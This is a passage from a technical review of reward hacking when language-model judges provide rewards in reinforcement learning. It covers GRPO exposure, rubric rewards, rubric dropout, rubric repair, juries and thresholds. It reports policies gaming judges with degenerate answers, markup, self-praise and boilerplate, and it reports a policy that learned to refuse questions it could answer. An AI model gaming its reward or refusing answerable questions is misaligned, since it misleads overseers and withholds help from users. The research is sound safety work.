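The policy exploited A first, although it initially produced B more often. In another run, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another only 61%, but the policy produced the second more than three times as often and exploited it first.

Lyu and colleagues' main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs, and was the pattern the policy had produced most often in only 2.

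Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The number of steps before exploitation was close to 280 divided by the exposure. For pattern A, the researchers' fitted formula predicted step 84, but exploitation began at step 60.

Accuracy on normal answers was again a misleading guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. A fine-tuned judge graded the policy's normal answers more accurately than the original judge it was tuned from, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one degenerate pattern on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

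#### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on problems that the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems that it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

GRPO's formula offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

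√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

At the start of training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, the formula gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so training reinforced a successful degenerate answer much more strongly on hard problems. A pattern also has to be accepted more often than the average answer in its group to spread. One that the judge accepts half the time would become more common where the average acceptance rate is 20% and less common where it is 64%. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

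#### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one instead, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in one of these two runs.

Removing a judge's most obvious flaw may therefore do little if training can also find the next one. The flaw that the judge accepts most often isn't necessarily the one to fix first, either. In the other two runs, the rule blocked that flaw, and the winner stayed the same.

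#### Planted patterns

These results don't show how often degenerate answers take over in ordinary training. The original model produced only 19 of them in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted them all, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by degenerate answers. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and in every run exposure again predicted which one the policy exploited first. This is good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first when several are available, at least for one small policy on mathematics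 problems.

### A judge's reward on school mathematics

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found reward hacking without deliberately planting a flaw to exploit. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also received small rewards for following the required format.

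The table gives accuracy on test problems, as measured by an exact check.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Exact check as reward | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge's score as reward | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. The smaller one improved but ended far below the level it reached with the exact check. During its training, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to raise the score by adding stray brackets and invented markup tags.

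Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited nothing unless they planted patterns, and several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast with Ackermann and colleagues' results. Ackermann and colleagues' judge read the whole answer and gave graded scores, so a policy could gain by adding superficial features to an ordinary attempt. A policy is more likely to produce such an answer by chance than a degenerate one. Ackermann and colleagues also used a learning rate at least three times as high.

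The methods in the last two rows of the table change how the policy is trained without changing the judge. Gradient regularisation steers the policy toward regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the judge's score, and they found that this method worked better than the penalty for drifting. They acknowledge it could fail if a judge overrates a broad range of answers. A general preference for longer answers might be such a case.

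### Optimising a prompt against a judge

Selection can find a judge's errors even when the policy's weights don't change. In prompt optimisation, one model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the software keeps the best-scoring version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment.

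In one loop, a judge checked whether a system's explanation of a contract problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the system's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding problems did not change.

Selection can also exploit flaws in the software around the judge. In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote a judge's prompt to bring the judge's code-quality scores closer to reference scores. One version replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's output no longer contained scores. The software silently recorded 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the broken prompt.

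Tuning a judge on a small labelled sample carries a similar risk. Wahi adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores on only 51.9%. A model had written the reference scores for the other 39, so different labelling may explain part of the drop. Wahi's results come from small test sets, single runs and one family of models, so they are better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

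### Order swaps during training

When the reward comes from pairwise comparisons, position bias is less dangerous than a preference for length, because the policy cannot choose where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. Randomizing the order turns position bias into noise, and judging both orders reduces that noise, but neither stops the policy from exploiting a bias toward length or style.

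Another option is to compare every answer in a group with the same baseline answer, always in the same order. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, a constant position effect adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. If the reward is only a win or a loss, a strong position bias could give every answer the same verdict and leave no training signal.

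The tie rule looks less suitable for training than for leaderboards, because it would turn many comparisons between similar answers from the same policy into ties, and a tie doesn't indicate which answer to reinforce.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of answers when collecting rewards. It tests order effects on fixed answers, where reversing the order changed one judge's result by 46.2 points. None of the studies discussed here trains the same policy with and without an order swap, so the swap's effect on the final policy is unknown.

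### Calibration during training

Some forms of calibration cannot affect GRPO. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. Platt scaling does this to a judge's log-odds, so it has no effect when the log-odds are the reward. When the reward is a probability, Platt scaling can change the gaps between answers but not their order.

A correction that takes length into account can change how answers rank, so it could stop the policy from raising its score by writing more. But it can correct only the patterns that appear in the labelled sample. At the rate Lyu and colleagues measured before planting any patterns, a random sample of 1,000 answers would have only about a 10% chance of containing a degenerate answer. The judge could therefore look well calibrated and still misjudge a kind of answer that training later makes common.

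No study discussed here trains a policy on a judge's score both before and after calibrating that score against human labels. The nearest experiments correct the training updates for known error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such method raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when researchers estimated a reward model's error rates from labelled answers. They report that nobody has tested these corrections where a policy can learn to get wrong answers accepted. A related correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes.

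### Instructions during training

The evidence on instructions is also indirect. Lyu and colleagues told four of their seven judges to reject nonsensical answers, and policies still exploited at least three of the four. Ackermann and colleagues warned their judge that answers might contain mistakes in reasoning, result or format, but the policy still raised its score with stray markup. Neither team ran the same judge without the instruction, so the warnings may have helped.

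Wahi did compare instructions, but only by testing the judge on fixed examples. Four rounds of rewriting, with stricter definitions and limits on scores, never raised exact agreement with the reference scores above its starting level of 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more matches out of 54 examples than with the starting prompt, so the gain could be chance.

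Exposure can be used to estimate how strong a warning would need to be. If a warning cut the judge's acceptance of pattern A from 90% to 45%, it would halve the exposure, and by Lyu and colleagues' timing formula the policy would take about twice as many steps to exploit the pattern. For the pattern to become less common from the start of training, the warning would have to push its acceptance rate below the average for the policy's answers, which was about 21% in that run. A warning that looks effective in an evaluation might therefore only delay the exploitation in training.

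## Rubric scores as rewards

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge checks each of the policy's answers against criteria written for the prompt, and the reward depends on how many criteria the answer meets. A judge that gives one overall score can reward anything it happens to favour. A rubric should tie credit to specific content, which might make the judge harder to exploit.

### Gains over a single overall score

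*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen's answers. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on the judge's score without a rubric, this raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

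The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is more trustworthy because those questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini was the grader both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit it in training could have raised its HealthBench score the same way.

Reference answers may explain more of the gain than the checklist format. In a smaller experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

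| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat grading with a reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points.

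In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to choose training examples. Qwen2.5-72B scored two answers to each prompt on every criterion, and a small program also checked any criterion that code could verify. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answers. Checklists were the only automatic reward they compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Its InFoBench score rose from 78.1 to 84.1, while training on the same judge's scores without a checklist lowered it to 76.1. The average gain was only 1.3 points on IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow the instructions. One trained reward model beat checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong as a general claim.

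This method scores all the answers before training starts, so the policy gets no feedback on new tricks it develops. Even so, some early models wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to answer directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's gains remain when better judges grade its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

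Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three jury members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

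By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new improvements were false by the jury's standard. The rate of false improvements also climbed by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

An exploitation rate can rise because real improvements become rarer, but results on HealthBench suggest that the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewards also got worse. Its score, as graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS kept its gains.

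The jury can be wrong too. Its members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, but each had a macro F1 of only about 0.80 against medical and science experts. GPT-OSS also scored about 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. A 4-to-6-point difference in ordinary grading was therefore associated with a very different outcome in training, though the study ran each judge only once per subject.

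Language models helped the team sort 53,447 false credits into three types. The examples here use the earlier question about a child with a fever:

- **Partly met criteria (36%):** the criterion asks for paracetamol and a dose based on weight, but the judge accepts an answer with no dose.
- **Unstated content (35%):** the criterion asks for a warning against aspirin, and the judge infers one from an answer that only recommends paracetamol.
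- **Loose matching (29%):** the criterion asks for specific signs that need urgent care, but the judge accepts general advice to watch the child closely.

The mix was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Splitting compound criteria may therefore help more than repeating that instruction.

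### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models regrade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
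3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with the rubric.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while with GPT-OSS it kept narrowing until the end. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the jury's peak score. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the jury's score had started to fall.

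A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. But the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so the developer can't use it to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong behavior.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for errors in the rubric by having the jury compare the original model with the one trained on GPT-OSS's medical rewards. The jury preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model met more of the criteria, but its answers had become worse in ways the rubric did not penalise.

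On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became 2.8 times as long. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS, a better judge, it still fell, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the decline. Its prompt required judges to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower than a shorter one with the same share of wrong claims.

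The researchers suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what to include. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. If an extra paragraph meets a criterion worth 5% of the total but adds a false claim that lowers the score by 2 percentage points, the reward still rises by 3 points. It rises by 5 if no criterion covers the false claim.

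During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the explanation but is only correlational evidence, because no run tested whether changing the rubric's balance would improve quality.

The policy's HealthBench score rose during the same run, so a rubric-based benchmark can miss this kind of decline. The HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* might hide a similar problem.

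### Following a known bias through training

A judge's biases are hard to tell apart in ordinary training, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time. One judge scored the answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The team counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success, so the bonus was large.

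Qwen3-4B was trained with four biases on each of two datasets, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find, as the idea of exposure would predict.

The table shows the step at which exploitation began. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

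| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with success. Training on real quality may make such features more common before the bonus has much effect. With three features per dataset, this order would appear in both datasets by chance 1 time in 36, so the pattern is only suggestive.

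Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began. The exception was the set structure, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploitation also reduced real ability. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Arena-Hard scores did not always show such damage. Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus led to an Arena-Hard score of 10.5, compared with 8.5 without a bonus, perhaps because Arena-Hard's judge also gives higher scores to self-praise.

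Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation, without seeing the bonus separately. The best version placed the start within 16 steps of the correct point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed the exploitation completely in three runs. Real biases may be harder to detect because they are usually weaker and occur together.

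### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric a less stable target by ignoring a random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge still grades every criterion, so dropout needs no extra judge calls.

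On average, dropout leaves the direction of the reward unchanged, but it adds more noise when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose answers A and B each lead over other answers by 4 points, A by meeting one criterion worth 4 points and B by meeting four worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but A's is either 0 or 4, while B's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

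They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to new prompts. Each late score in the table is the average of Claude's grades over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
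| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the late score with dropout was below the peak without it, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. The peak partly reflects luck because it is the best of about 30 measurements, but luck can't explain a gap of 10 points or more in science. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't afford a stronger judge to show when to stop.

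Some of the gains could also be due to chance, because almost every result comes from a single run. Two separate training runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower score is no better than the score without dropout.

A rubric may contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If two near-duplicates each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both are dropped only 25% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

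The team also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which a prompt's answers differ. With this weighting, the 8B medical policy's late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 with the ordinary rubric, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

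1. One model writes a bad answer that it expects to pass every criterion.
2. The judge applies the rubric, and if the answer passes, a separate model checks that it really has a serious fault.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The judge confirms that the bad answer now loses credit, and a reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria remain.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion about location.

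On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

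The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.6%, compared with 40.0% for the best competing method. After adjustment for answer length, RubricArmor led with 33.6% compared with 31.9%. This suggests that the policy relied less on writing longer answers, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues call it only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would track a stronger judge's scores during training, as the dropout experiments did.

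### Negative criteria and updated rubrics

Negative criteria are a more direct way to correct a rubric that mostly rewards adding content. RIFL, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, adds a fixed set of negative criteria to penalise known tricks. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists include a criterion against off-topic material for a similar purpose.

But it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. A fixed list of faults also covers only the tricks someone anticipated, and Lyu and colleagues' policies quickly switched to a new pattern after a rule blocked the one they were exploiting. The judge must also recognise each fault, which can be harder than noticing that an answer mentions a topic.

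Updating the rubric during training could catch tricks as they appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that do this by comparing pairs of answers and writing new criteria from the differences. They suggest testing updated rubrics and targeted negative criteria, but their experiments include neither. Such a test would also help show whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline in quality.

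Updating a rubric makes progress harder to measure, since the reward may fall only because the criteria have become stricter. A developer would also need a fixed test to track progress, preferably one that doesn't use the training judge or its rubrics.

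## Juries, references and stricter thresholds as rewards

A rubric changes what the judge checks. A developer can also change how judgments become a reward by combining several judges, giving the judge a reference answer, or accepting only answers the judge is very sure about.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers combined reward models before they combined LLM judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality, so they could see when the policy got worse.

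When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, choosing among up to 12,500 answers by mean score eventually led to worse picks. The other two rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the decline in quality but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which lowered final quality.

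Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ensembles worked better than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining, but policies still exploited the errors that all members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too wordy when it was for overall quality. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less compute by giving one model three scoring heads, and this design performs about as well as three separate models.

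### A jury of four models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a similar limit with LLM judges. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a judge would call the answer correct. When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it was correct.

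The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four models: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, even though a single low probability sharply reduces an average of logarithms. If three judges give a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The policy had found styles of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

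A few reference answers helped more than the extra judges. When the judge was given the correct answer on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithm may also contribute. With a reference, the judge might give a right answer a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, a difference of 6.9 in reward. Without a reference, it might give a persuasive wrong answer 0.99 and a less persuasive one 0.95, a difference of only 0.04. Even if only 1% of problems have references, they contribute an average difference of 0.07 per problem, which is still more than 0.04. Standard GRPO would remove most of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, but this experiment used a version without that step.

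### What shared errors imply

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why a jury can fail in this way. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error on an answer is c + u. The part c is the same for every judge, and each judge has its own independent u. For a jury of J judges,

variance of the jury's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

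Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The table compares two invented juries of five.

| Jury | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the jury's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Jury A's members agree more closely, but its error variance is more than three times as large. No one can tell this from the scores alone, because raising an answer's quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged.

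Searching for high scores makes the error larger. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the jury overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

√(2v × ln K)

plus any general leniency on that prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the jury's error. The limit for jury A rises from 1.47 with 8 answers to 2.08 with 64, and for jury B from 0.79 to 1.12.

This result assumes that the errors average zero over the answers searched and are rarely extreme. In an adaptive search, both conditions must hold after each round. Reinforcement learning can violate them by making overrated answers more common, and Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee doesn't cover such training. Their theory identifies which errors remain after averaging but doesn't predict how far a policy will exploit them.

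### Minimum, mean or majority

The next table compares three ways to combine scores from three judges. The scores are invented, and a judge passes any answer it scores 6 or higher.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but plain | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | Pass |
| Trick that fools one judge | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | Fail |
| Trick that fools two judges | 10, 10, 2 | 7.3 | 2 | Pass |
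| Trick that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | Pass |
| Good, but one judge doubts it | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | Pass |

The mean rewards all three tricks more than the sound answer. The minimum catches the first two tricks but also penalises a good answer that one judge wrongly scores low. The majority vote passes that answer, but it gives every passing answer the same reward, so the policy can't learn which one is best. No rule catches the trick that fools all three judges.

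The evidence doesn't favour one rule. Coste and colleagues found the minimum safer than the mean, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean with a disagreement penalty. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, 44 of which had at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, choosing by the minimum gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. These differences are too small to show which rule is better, and the test involved no training. None of the studies discussed here trains the same policy with all three rules and LLM judges.

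### Rejections that spread to new questions

Taking the jurors' minimum score makes a jury stricter, as does raising the threshold for accepting an answer. Yue and Vance studied how strictness affects a policy in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

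Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 new ones. The five main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. At a threshold of 0.5, judges accepted many wrong answers, and policies trained with the Qwen judge learned to answer almost every question. Raising the threshold discouraged guessing but also made the judges reject more correct answers.

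Errors about single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The difference was only 3 points on new questions, because the policy had mostly memorised individual answers. Correct knowledge didn't carry over much either. Rewards based on the correct answers, or on a much stronger judge, fixed only about one more answer per 100 new questions than a reward that used neither.

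The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When the reward accepted long wrong answers, policies wrote longer answers to these questions in all eight runs. A judge's verbosity bias can therefore affect how a policy answers questions it wasn't trained on.

#### Twelve answers about former states

Llama also learned to refuse a whole kind of question when the judge often rejected correct answers to it. The judges often rejected correct capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. The training data had 17 questions of this kind, and Llama answered 12 correctly before training. At its strictest threshold, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused 98% of the questions about the 187 other former-state capitals it had answered correctly before, but only 1% of those about the 65 present-day ones. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying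 "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the former-state questions it had refused.

To confirm the cause, they copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a milder threshold and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals when the reward accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Across three runs of each version, refusals ranged from 0% to 13% when the answers were accepted and from 79% to 100% when they were rejected. In a stricter version, rejecting four of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

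In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a policy could avoid wrongful rejections by changing how it wrote its answers. Here, the judge's rejections depended on the question, which the policy could not change, and the policy could earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know".

Training also widened the gap between topics. When Llama answered correctly, one judge would still have rejected the answer 84% of the time if the question concerned a former state, but only 46% of the time if the state still exists. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

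#### Threshold, jury and reference compared

The table shows results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. True reward is the average score on new questions, with 100 points for a right answer and 50 for "I don't know".

| Reward | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Known former-state capitals refused | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 18% | 1% | 0% | 81.7 |
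| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the answer key | 6% | 26% | 42% | 81.0 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 2% | 48% | 88% | 74.3 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | Under 1% | 61% | 98% | 69.0 |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% | Under 1% | 65% | 95% | 67.6 |
| Qwen judge with the reference, threshold 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 0% | 85.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a reference | 12% | 7% | 0% | 84.2 |
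| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 2% | 83.7 |

The second row has a third as many wrong answers as the first and almost the same true reward, but Llama lost an average of 42% of the former-state capitals, with a range of 10% to 68% across runs. Strictness alone explains little of this loss, because policies that said "I don't know" about as often, but whose reward rejected right answers at random, lost only about 5%. At the strictest threshold, random rejections removed 54%, so strictness explains more of the loss there.

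Refusals remained high with the five-judge majority vote, at 85% for Qwen and 95% for Llama. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but the judges often rejected the same right answers. In a comparison of four judges, when one rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The strict jury therefore rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers. With a looser threshold, it would have rejected two or four, depending on the policy, but Yue and Vance did not train with that version.

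The reference avoided the loss because the judge could accept right answers without accepting many wrong ones, but it did not protect against an extreme threshold. When the judge with the reference accepted only 35% of answers, Llama refused roughly 73% of the former-state capitals. About 83% of Llama's original answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 35% must reject more than half of the right ones, however accurate it is.

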